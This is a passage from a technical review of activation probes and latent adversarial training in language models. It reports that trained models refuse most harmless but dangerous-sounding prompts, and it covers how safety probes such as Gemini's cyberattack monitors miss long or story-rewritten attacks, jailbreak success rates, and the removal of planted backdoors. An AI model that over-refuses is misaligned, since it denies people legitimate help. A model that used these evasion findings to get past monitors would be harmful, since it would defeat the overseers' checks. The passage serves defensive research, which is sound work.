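where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 1 allows an AUROC of 0.76, a separation of 2 allows 0.92, and a separation of 4 allows 0.998. No nonlinear classifier can do better in this case.

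Now put the two clouds on a sphere of radius R. A linear probe measures the chord between them, which can't exceed 2R however far apart they are along the surface. If σ is the spread of each class along the chord, and the classes are compact, then

best linear AUROC ≈ Φ( chord / (√2 σ) ) ≤ Φ( √2 R/σ )

The right-hand side is the curvature ceiling. Hai and Li write it in terms of the curvature κ = 1/R², so a more sharply curved surface has a lower ceiling. For example, when σ = R, the ceiling is 0.92, while two classes at opposite ends of the sphere would reach 0.987 if the arc between them were flattened.

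They checked the formula on artificial spheres of known curvature, scoring with the true best direction, and it was off by at most 0.013. As the classes moved apart, AUROC kept rising on a flat surface but levelled off as predicted on the spheres.

A curved boundary recovered almost none of the loss. Hai and Li trained two nonlinear probes, a kernel classifier and a small neural network, on the most sharply curved spheres. Neither did better than the linear probe. Even a detector given the exact sphere, which measured distances along its surface, reached only 0.934, against 0.933 for the linear probe. The noise in this experiment pushed points in every direction, off the sphere as well as along it. The ceiling drops below 0.95 only when σ exceeds about 0.86 R, and noise that large also obscures a point's original position on the sphere. A nonlinear probe could do better if the noise only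 moved points along the surface.

Curvature did not limit the linear probes in real models. Hai and Li tested four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B on gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named the attribute, the linear probe's AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, with separations between 8 and 40. They also estimated curvature, but their estimator is imprecise, so they draw only qualitative conclusions from it. The perfect scores are stronger evidence, because they would have been lower if curvature had limited the probes. With 300 sentences per test, the nonlinear probes usually did slightly worse than the linear one, probably because they need more data.

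The theory covers only the case where curvature hurts a linear probe by shortening the distance between two compact classes. A linear probe can also fail because of a class's shape. For example, if the weekdays lie on a circle, no single line separates Monday and Thursday from the other days. But one line can cut off Monday and another can cut off Thursday, each giving a negative score only to the day it cuts off. The product of the two scores is then negative only for Monday and Thursday, so a quadratic probe can classify all seven days correctly.

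### Weak probes that have nothing to do with smoothness

A probe can also score badly because most of its examples carry no information about the attribute. In one test by Hai and Li, only 30 percent of the sentences named the attribute. The rest were neutral, such as ones about "the person", and had random labels. AUROC in the same 24 combinations fell from 1.0 to about 0.70, with a range of 0.67 to 0.73.

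With α for the share of sentences that carry a marker, which they call purity, the best possible AUROC is

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The terms cover comparisons where both sentences carry a marker, only one does, or neither does. If neither does, the ranking is random. For large separations, the formula simplifies to ½ + α(2 − α)/2, which is 0.755 at a purity of 30 percent. The probes scored slightly lower because they had few training examples. With the separation measured only on the marked sentences, the formula predicted AUROC across nine purity levels with a median error of 0.015.

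The formula assumes that neutral activations lie midway between the classes, and under that assumption no classifier can score higher than the formula predicts. A probe can therefore get a mediocre score even when the surface is perfectly flat and the model represents gender clearly. An experimenter who blamed nonlinear geometry for a score of 0.70 would have the wrong cause. One remedy is to score the marked sentences separately, since the same probe direction should do very well on them.

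A small sample makes this worse. Hai and Li calculate that with 300 sentences, a test can't reliably distinguish a probe's score from chance unless at least 5 or 6 percent of the sentences carry a marker, however well the model separates the groups. Below that level, a null result isn't evidence about whether the model separates them.

### False alarms from overlapping features

A linear probe can classify its training data perfectly and still fail when a new feature appears. Suppose the probe has a unit-length direction w, the concept adds 4 to its reading, and the threshold is 2. A feature absent from the training data overlaps with w by 0.3. At strength 8, this feature adds 2.4 to the reading, which is enough to cross the threshold even without the concept. Random directions rarely overlap this much. At the typical overlap of 1/64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the same feature would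 add only 0.125.

Training can prevent such false alarms if the data include the second feature in both classes. Training then tilts w until it is perpendicular to that feature, which lowers the concept's own reading only from 4 to 3.8. Hai and Li's formulas give a similar result. Suppose the classes have a separation of 4, and a nuisance feature has an overlap of 0.5 and varies three times as much as the ordinary noise. The AUROC of a probe that points straight along the concept then drops from 0.998 to 0.94, while that of a probe that has learned to tilt stays at 0.99. Most of the damage therefore comes from features that training didn't cover.

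Correlations in the training data can also skew the direction a probe learns. When Hai and Li selected training sentences so that gender correlated with whether the sentence was about a profession or a personality trait, AUROC on balanced test data fell from 0.699 to 0.615. The results at intermediate levels of correlation were noisy.

They also found false alarms on text that looks neutral. They trained gender probes on sentences with explicit gender markers, then ran them on 160 sentences about an unnamed person in a profession. In all six models, the probes' scores followed occupational stereotypes, separating male-dominated from female-dominated professions with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.87. The model may be inferring the person's likely gender from the profession. In that case, the probe reads the activation correctly and is wrong only about the text, so the error isn't interference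 in the strict sense, but a monitor's user would still get a false alarm.

### Whether a higher score means more of the concept

The score from a probe trained on yes-or-no labels need not measure intensity. In the flat case with two equal clouds, w·h + c is exactly the log-odds that the example belongs to the positive class. A mildly rude sentence and a vicious one can both be clearly rude, so a higher score means more certainty that a sentence is rude, and only sometimes means that it is ruder.

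Graded scores can still work if the training labels are graded. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate from 0 to 10, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without the rating question. On new stories, the typical error was about 0.9 points. They passed the scores through a fitted curve that only rises, so the result is stronger evidence that the score increases with the concept than that it increases in proportion to it. The probes also predict the model's own ratings, which is easier to justify than predicting a fact about the world.

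Steering along the probe direction does not test this claim, because adding αw to an activation raises the probe's reading at that layer by α‖w‖² regardless of what the model does afterwards.

### Two boundaries in different places

The sigmoid example from earlier shows how an accurate probe can have its boundary in the wrong place. Let x be the position along a line in activation space, and let the model deceive with probability

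y = sigmoid(40(x − 0.5))

Suppose the honest training examples lie near x = 0 and the deceptive ones near x = 0.6, where the chance of deception is 98 percent. A probe with its threshold halfway between them, at 0.3, classifies every training example correctly, but the model's behaviour changes at 0.5. The probe therefore flags x = 0.4 as deceptive, although the chance of deception there is 1.8 percent. It also gives opposite labels to 0.29 and 0.31, where the chance is below 0.1 percent at both points, and the same label to 0.45 and 0.55, although the chance rises from 12 to 88 percent between them.

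Here the probe's errors are false alarms. If the deceptive training examples had been near x = 1.4, the halfway threshold would have been at 0.7 and the probe would have missed cases where the model was almost certain to deceive. The labels don't determine where the threshold should go, because any threshold in the gap between the two groups is equally accurate on them. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) confirms that probes trained on the same fixed embeddings can have different boundaries.

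An interpolation experiment could measure the gap directly, but there seem to be no published experiments that read a probe along such a path. It would be cheap. The score of a linear probe at the starting layer changes at a constant rate along a straight path from activation A to activation B, so the probe crosses its threshold t at the fraction

(t − s(A)) / (s(B) − s(A))

of the way, which an experimenter can calculate without running the model. The experimenter would still have to measure where the output changes fastest, because in GPT-2 that point varied considerably from path to path. Probes at later layers might have smaller gaps, since the intervening layers would already have moved most activations onto one plateau or the other.

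*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) provides the clearest measured gap between a probe's accuracy and that of the model's own answers. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half were valid, and half had been made invalid by one change of meaning. The model answered yes every time. A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 90 percent on logical structures absent from its training data.

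Much of this information also reached the output. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.89. But this difference was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the decision threshold away from zero raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy nearly as much, mostly by bringing the average difference close to zero.

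The model and the probe were therefore using related information with very different cut-offs. A constant offset in the final scores is enough to produce this gap, even without a plateau. The gap also largely disappears with model size. Qwen3-4B answered 93 percent correctly, and its yes and no answers were roughly balanced. Part of the probe's success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe trained without the premises still reached 0.82.

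*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that a probe that beats the model's chosen answer does not show that information was lost before the output, because the scores behind the answer may still contain it. This general warning applies to *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), in which a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74 percent of the cases that a model got wrong. Comparing that probe with the model's scores for each candidate answer would be more informative than comparing it with the model's final choice.

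### Readings the model doesn't use

The mismatch can be in direction as well as position. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B when the model had been told to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into features, then ranked the features twice, once by their alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 11 to 14 percent of the top features in one ranking were also top features in the other, though this is far more than chance would produce.

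Removing 16 features that were high on both lists changed the model's answer in 13 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. The features that mattered only to the probe changed its output about five times as much as the shared ones did. Part of the mismatch may come from the ranking method, which ignores how active a feature usually is. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the features they selected changed the answer in 17.6 percent of cases. A probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features the model uses, but the probe still provides useful evidence.

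A similar separation appears in models that process speech. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read a speaker's emotion from directions outside those that determine the model's answer, and that replacing the directions the probes read changed at most about 2 percent of answers. Conversely, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which steering vectors changed the output in 5 of 72 task-model combinations where none of three decoders could find the answer in the activation. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the model lacks the information.

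### Why a good probe direction can steer badly

Steering with a probe means adding a multiple of its weights w to the activation. This can go wrong even if the probe is as accurate as possible, because the best direction for telling two classes apart usually isn't the direction in which they differ.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so Δ = (1, 0). Both coordinates have noise with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The best probe is then proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, which gives the direction (1, −0.9). Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first, which raises the best AUROC from 0.76 with the first coordinate alone to 0.95. But steering along (1, −0.9) also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. Steering with the difference between the averages, (1, 0), leaves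 the second coordinate unchanged.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe adding a probe's weights to an activation as a type mismatch, because an activation is a position and a probe is a rule for measuring positions. If someone changes the units of one coordinate so that its values become ten times as large, the matching probe weight must shrink to a tenth of its size to give the same reading. The result of adding the weight to the coordinate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

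They propose a correction for activations that feed directly into a softmax, such as those after the last layer. Let each word have a vector γ, so that its score is h·γ, and let φ(h) be the average of all the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities at activation h. Ordinary steering adds the probe's weights to h. Dual steering looks for a new activation h′ that satisfies

φ(h′) = φ(h) + t w

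Park and colleagues proved that, of all activations with the same probe score, this one changes the next-word probabilities least, as measured by the KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one. It also changes everything other than the target concept least, if we further assume that the concept only shifts probability within matched pairs, such as "father" and "mother", in the same proportion for each pair, and doesn't affect the probability of words such as "friend".

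For a small change in h, φ changes by the covariance matrix of the word vectors times that change. Dual steering therefore multiplies w by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which shrinks the step in directions where likely words differ most. At the last layer, the covariance matrix is the same sensitivity matrix that Azizi and colleagues used to compute most of their sharp directions, so both methods avoid moving far in directions to which the next word is most sensitive.

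In one example, Gemma-3-4B was steered to change a verb to the third person. Ordinary steering gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". The theorem doesn't cover the middle layers where people usually steer, because those activations don't feed directly into a softmax. Reading and steering directions also differ in those layers, but the best correction there may be different.

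The story experiment fits this account. When Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama along a probe's direction at a single layer, the later layers cancelled the effect, so they had to steer seven layers at once to get one. Steering along the difference between average activations worked at a single layer. Probe accuracy also did not predict the effect of steering in Yap's experiments with a 35-billion-parameter model.

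Probe directions can still steer well. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used them to change Llama-3.3-70B's risk-taking in a lottery and its altruism in a bargaining game. Probe steering often worked better than simply telling the model to adopt a persona, though its advantage was smaller over more careful prompts. Experimenters who want a probe mainly for steering have to test its steering effect separately.

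### Probes at work

For detecting harmful requests, a flat boundary is nearly as good as a curved one. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with higher powers of the activation:

score = c + w·h + Σ λ (u·h)ᵏ, summed over powers k from 2 to 5 and over 64 learned directions u for each power

Each term has its own coefficient λ. With the sum left out, this is the ordinary linear probe. They trained both on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to evade safeguards. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

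| Model | Linear probe | Degree-5 polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The gain is larger for some kinds of harmful prompt, up to 10 percent in accuracy, but overall it is small compared with the drop on new data. The linear probe for Gemma scored 97.8 on prompts held back from the training set and almost ten points less on the separate test set, and the polynomial probe dropped nearly as much. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found larger drops. Its probes for malicious inputs were more than 98 percent accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data, which the paper attributes to superficial patterns the probes had learned.

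Google DeepMind faced this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which informed the probes now used in public versions of Gemini. The simplest probe averages w·h over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 14 percent of short attacks, but 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts.

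This failure also has little to do with geometry. Suppose ordinary tokens score −2 and attack tokens score 8. If the attack takes up 500 of 900,000 tokens, the average is −1.994, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. A second probe, which used the same kind of linear score but took the highest value of a running average over recent tokens, missed only 1.7 percent of the long attacks. A third, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, passes each activation through a small neural network and then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

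| Error | Linear, plain average | Linear, highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless conversations about security | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
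| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories to evade detection | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The running average catches the attacks but also flags three quarters of harmless conversations about security. Taking the highest value over a long conversation means any misleading token could trigger an alarm, so overlap with related topics matters much more than in a plain average. The selected probe avoids most of these errors without training on long prompts. Training a similar probe directly on long prompts gave slightly better overall results but cost 22 times as much.

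The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge and 6.2 percent for the plain linear average. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judge. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining the two. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the roughly 8 percent in between go to the judge. This gives a lower error than either achieves alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe's scores need to be reliable only at the extremes, so an imprecise boundary does less harm. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the problem of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

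## What latent adversarial training assumes and where it fails

Unlike probing, latent adversarial training changes the model. It trains the model to behave well at every point within a distance ε of the activations that the training prompts produce. It assumes that this region contains the failures that future inputs will cause, or at least that fixing the failures inside it also fixes those outside.

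### One training step

In the min-max objective given earlier, the inner search looks for the most damaging perturbation δ of length at most ε. Nobody can find it exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with a method called projected gradient descent. One training step goes like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt up to the chosen layer and save the activation f(x). Set δ to zero or to a small random vector.
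2. Run the remaining layers on f(x) + δ, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ a short way in the direction that makes the model behave worse.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, typically 8 to 16 times.
5. Hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the model behaves well on f(x) + δ, usually while also training it on ordinary, unperturbed examples.

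He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight search steps take about two thirds of the computation. The search can miss the worst δ, so a low final training loss may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

An untargeted search maximises −log P(c), where c is the harmless answer. For their targeted search, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, paired each prompt with a harmless answer c and a harmful answer r, and searched for the δ that minimises

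−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

The weight update then minimises the same expression with c and r swapped. The search perturbs only the prompt tokens, because the search and the update use different answers. In the experiments, perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius, usually worked better than perturbing one.

### The two founding papers

Casper and colleagues wanted to fix failures that developers don't know about. They planted trojans in three kinds of model, so that a trigger in the input caused a wrong output, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training with two baselines. One was ordinary adversarial training, which for text meant perturbing the token embeddings. The other added random perturbations of the same length as the adversarial ones to the activations.

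The clearest gains came from ResNet-50, an image classifier, tested against 18 kinds of attack not used in its training. The measure was the area under the trade-off curve between accuracy on clean images and robustness. Latent training improved this area by 68 percent more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image. The advantage was only 1.5 percent for trojans triggered by natural features, and about 1 percent for a text classifier that flags descriptions of injuries.

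In Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training removed the same trojans better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, all three methods strengthened a trojan. This is a weakness in a method meant for unforeseen failures, and it could happen if the trigger moves the activation to a region the search did not cover.

Sheshadri and colleagues moved on to failures they could describe in advance. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests, with and without adversarial perturbations to its embeddings and middle layers, and measured how often six attacks succeeded:

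| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (optimised tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG (optimised tokens) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
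| Many-shot prompt combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The table doesn't separate the effect of perturbing middle layers from that of perturbing embeddings. The Llama 2 experiments also tested embedding perturbations alone, and adding the deeper ones gave the best average robustness. This combination also used about 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, which trains on text attacks. The absolute figures depend heavily on the grader. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 54 percent with a second automatic grader, instead of 8.9 percent.

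Their backdoor experiment is stronger evidence for the assumption, because the training data didn't contain the triggers. They took five models that had been backdoored to answer harmfully after a secret keyword, and trained them to prefer harmless answers. Adding latent perturbations to this training helped a great deal in all five models. On prompts containing one of the keywords, for example, a reward model scored the answers at −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after training with latent perturbations.

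### Where the radius stops

Suppose the output in the sigmoid example, which rises steeply around x = 0.5, is the probability of a harmful answer, and training perturbs an activation at x = 0. Perturbations within a radius of 0.3 raise that probability to at most 0.0003, so the model already looks robust. With a radius of 0.6, perturbations can raise it to 0.98 in the same model.

Training with a radius of 0.3 accomplishes very little. Even if it halves the worst output in the ball, the boundary only has to move from 0.5 to 0.517. With a radius of 0.6, training has a real failure to correct, and reducing the output at 0.6 to 1 percent moves the boundary to about 0.715. However, an input that pushes the activation to 0.8 still succeeds 97 percent of the time.

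A real model has many boundaries at different distances. In interpolation experiments on GPT-2, they were roughly 12 to 28 units from the start of a typical path between two real activations, so a single radius of 20 would reach only some of them. An adversarial search probably finds nearer boundaries in other directions, but we have no reason to expect those to be equally distant for every prompt either.

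Researchers choose the perturbation size, ε, by trying several values. Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret or to select in a principled way. After a search over layers and radii, He and colleagues chose layer 4 with ε = 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 with 1.5 for Qwen-2.5-3B and layer 4 with 0.5 for Pythia-1.4B. In one of their unlearning experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had to reduce ε when they moved the perturbation to an earlier layer, because otherwise the model failed to unlearn at all. This tuning finds the radius that works best against known attacks, so it is weaker evidence of protection against the unknown attacks that the method is meant to stop.

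The choice of layer matters too. He and colleagues kept the model's weights frozen and trained a small correction to the activations at one layer. The correction was much less effective in late layers than in early or middle ones. They argue that by then the disturbance has spread through many layers, so a small correction has little chance of removing it.

### Searching from a plateau

A gradient search makes little progress on a plateau because the slope there is close to zero. In the sigmoid example, the untargeted loss is −log(1 − y), and its slope at x = 0 is 8 × 10⁻⁸. If each step moves x by a tenth of the slope, the search needs about three million steps to leave the plateau. A search with 16 steps would find nothing dangerous in the ball, even if the radius were 0.6.

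The targeted loss is −log y, and its slope at the same point has a magnitude of about 40, because the logarithm magnifies small differences between tiny probabilities. A targeted search therefore leaves this plateau immediately. This could partly explain why untargeted training did much worse than targeted training against GCG and prefilling in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison. A targeted search also has the simpler advantage of looking for the failure the attacker wants.

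Changing the loss doesn't help if the flatness arises earlier in the network. The plateaus in GPT-2 Large come from its MLPs, well before the final softmax. In the earlier six-layer example, where every layer pulls x towards the nearer end, the slope at x = 0 is exactly zero after the first layer, so no loss applied at the output can restore the gradient. In measured plateaus, the output still drifts slowly, so the gradient is small but usually usable.

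Many implementations normalise the gradient so that every step has the same length, however shallow the slope. He and colleagues' version of latent adversarial training took eight steps of length ε/5, enough to reach the edge of the ball from anywhere inside it. This solves the problem completely when there is only one coordinate, but with more coordinates the direction of the gradient matters too, and on a plateau that direction may have little to do with where the boundary is.

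Suppose the loss has a boundary along one coordinate and a faint slope along another:

loss = sigmoid(40(x₁ − 0.5)) + 0.001 x₂

At the origin, the slope is 0.00000008 along x₁ and 0.001 along x₂. Normalised steps go almost exactly along x₂ and stop at the edge of the ball. With a radius of 0.6, the search ends at a loss of about 0.0006, although the same ball contains a point with a loss of 0.98. Starting from a random point barely helps, because a random vector has very little of its length along any given direction. Several long searches from different starting points would be more likely to find the high loss, but each one repeats the part of training that takes the most compute.

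The size and number of steps, rather than the stated radius, may limit the search. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses a learning rate of 0.001, a radius of 6 and 16 steps. With plain gradient steps, δ could reach that radius only if the gradient had an average length of at least 375, though an optimiser that rescales its steps would behave differently. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) removes the radius by setting ε to infinity and lets the number of steps limit the attack. This leaves one less setting to tune but makes the size of the ball depend on how steep the loss is.

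### Activations that no text produces

A larger perturbation radius can reach failures that a smaller one misses, but most of the points within a large radius lie away from any activation the model will encounter. If natural activations lay near a 20-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space, a random perturbation would have only about 7 percent of its length along that surface. Adversarial perturbations aren't random, but nothing in the training objective keeps them near the surface. Training then targets failures that no prompt can cause, and the resulting weight changes can harm ordinary behaviour.

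Perturbing a token's embedding can easily produce a vector that is not the embedding of any real token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) found that the nearest real token to each perturbed embedding was generally the original one, even though the perturbation had changed the representation substantially. Such vectors might still be useful stand-ins for real attacks, but only if training on them generalises to those attacks.

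Sheshadri and colleagues called a spherical ball of allowed perturbations "arguably unnatural", because activations vary more in some directions than in others. They stretched the ball in the directions where activations naturally vary more, and tested this on a model that was supposed to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less than with their standard setup, but it also lost less general ability. The experiment also switched to training a small add-on to the weights, so the shape of the ball may not explain the whole difference.

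*Same Question, Different Words* aims to make models answer equally well however a user phrases a question. The paraphrases that Llama-2-13B-chat answered worst tended to lie further from the original question in activation space, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between the distance and the drop in quality. The inner search therefore looks for the longest δ that raises the model's loss by no more than a small margin, instead of limiting the length of δ. This assumes that a faithful paraphrase wouldn't raise the loss much.

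In the sigmoid example, a margin of 0.05 lets the search move towards the boundary as far as x = 0.43, regardless of where ε would have stopped it. This is appealing because the search adapts to the boundary's position, but it can also run indefinitely in any direction where the output is flat. Consistent with this, the measured perturbations kept growing throughout the search, and changing the margin from 0.01 to 0.10 hardly affected their length.

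The gains were small. A judge compared each answer with GPT-4's, and in Llama-3-8B the score for the worst paraphrase of each question was 1.44 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.99 percent with the new method, and 2.04 percent with plain latent adversarial training. The new method scored 4.98 percent in a separate set of runs with the same model and benchmark, so scores varied more between runs or settings than between methods.

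The same experiments give some idea of how much the perturbations reduce performance without refusal training. On an easy set of science questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 63 percent after plain latent adversarial training. Mistral-7B lost only about one point on the same questions, and Llama's other scores hardly changed. Off-manifold training is a plausible cause of the large drop, but a drop in one model on one test could also come from a badly chosen perturbation radius.

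### From perturbed activations to real prompts

Making a model robust to perturbations of its activations is easier than making it robust to prompts. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that perturbing activations could undo refusals in 12 open models, and that fine-tuning under such perturbations made the models more resistant without much loss of general ability. They describe the perturbations as small, but each was about as long as the activation itself. Adding a vector of equal length at right angles to an activation turns it by 45 degrees, slightly further than the 40 degrees at which GPT-2's output began to change. The result is therefore compatible with wide plateaus, and it is weak evidence about robustness to prompts, which can't move activations freely.

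He and colleagues provide a more direct test of transfer. They trained classifiers under latent perturbations of the last 20 tokens at one layer, then attacked them with GCG, which appended ten optimised tokens to the text. The table shows how often the attack changed a correct answer:

| Task and model | No defence | Latent adversarial training | R2D2, trained on text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
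| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 58% |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 35% |
| Film reviews, Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 19% |
| Spam, Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 29% | 11% |
| Password checking, Pythia-1.4B | 92% | 88% | 4% |

On film reviews, robustness transferred very well and even exceeded that of R2D2, although more rounds of training might have improved R2D2's results. On the password task, latent training barely helped, while training on real attacks nearly eliminated the problem. The password prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so adding ten tokens changes them drastically. He et al. suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the attack is about as long as the prompt.

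A ball of radius ε also describes appended text badly, because it is defined around the activations of tokens in the training prompt, and the attack adds tokens that have no counterpart there. Any protection against these added tokens must come from generalisation. The number of covered tokens also matters. When He and colleagues trained their small correction on only the last token of Pythia's input, GCG succeeded 61 percent of the time. Widening the window to 20 tokens reduced this to 26 percent. The gap arises because attention carries the disturbance from uncorrected tokens into the final one.

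Ordinary rephrasing can defeat a defence without any optimised tokens. Hu and colleagues point out that models trained to resist elaborate attacks may still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They split the remaining risk into two errors. The first is failing to find the worst perturbation near a training prompt, which adversarial training addresses. The second is training on prompts that don't represent what people will write, which a better search near the training prompts can't fix.

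Their remedy is to generate more varied prompts with a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to requests that might produce it, and then to apply adversarial perturbations around those prompts. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that if the loss never exceeds M and the generated prompts differ from the real distribution by at most τ in total variation (half the summed differences in probability), the estimated risk is off by at most 2Mτ. For a loss between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.2. However, τ is hard to estimate because nobody has the true distribution of harmful prompts to compare with. *MixAT* (2025) takes a related approach, combining attacks on the text with continuous perturbations.

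How far a small rewording moves an activation also depends on the model. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in vectors instead of written words. In text-only models, minimal changes to the input made the reasoning vectors much less similar to the original ones, but the vectors stayed comparatively stable in models that also process images. A radius that covers most small rewordings in one kind of model could miss them in another.

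### Robustness from 66 statements

A bigger problem for the local picture is that training sometimes works even when the perturbation balls can't plausibly contain the attacks. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) replaced harmful requests with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires. For example, the model had to disagree with "I insult people" while the perturbations pushed it to agree. They used the usual settings, a radius of 6 and perturbations at the embedding and four deeper layers.

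After 30 training steps, Qwen3-8B refused nearly all of a standard set of harmful requests, alone or combined with five kinds of jailbreak. Activations for "I insult people" and for an optimised attack on a chemistry question are presumably far apart. If so, the training must have changed something they share. Merzouk and colleagues suspect that personality traits and avoiding harm rely on common structure in the model, but they haven't tested this on its activations.

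Some of the robustness may come from damage, since a model that can no longer answer well is also hard to misuse. Shuffling the answers at random, or reversing them so that the model learned to agree with the bad statements, also made attacks fail eventually, but only after the model had lost much of its general ability. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), which uses an earlier version of the method, reports instead that reversed answers made Llama 3 more vulnerable to most attacks. The choice of answers therefore matters, though perhaps less once training goes on for long enough.

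The comparison also shows how much standard latent adversarial training can require. It used 4,947 harmful prompts with refusals, plus 165,297 harmless prompts to preserve the model's abilities. The costs to usefulness, as Le and colleagues measured them, were severe:

| Measure | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, latent adversarial training | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, latent adversarial training |
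|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 24.4% | 7.7% | 75.4% | 45.8% |
| General knowledge | 46.4% | 43.8% | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Score on harmless requests | 78% | 13% | 99% | 92% |

Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their Llama 2 still complied with 96 percent of harmless requests. The two teams used different requests and probably different system prompts, but such a wide gap suggests that the side effects depend strongly on the details. The damage barely shows on general knowledge questions, so a developer who checked only those would miss most of it.

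Excessive refusal is a more consistent drawback. Merzouk and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-8B refused 53 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The version trained on personality statements refused 66 percent, and a version with standard latent adversarial training refused 99 percent. In Le and colleagues' experiments, training on personality statements led to refusal of 97.3 percent of such prompts, close to the 99.6 percent for standard training. Part of the drop in successful attacks therefore comes from a general tendency to refuse more prompts, including harmless ones.

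### Whether training moves the boundaries

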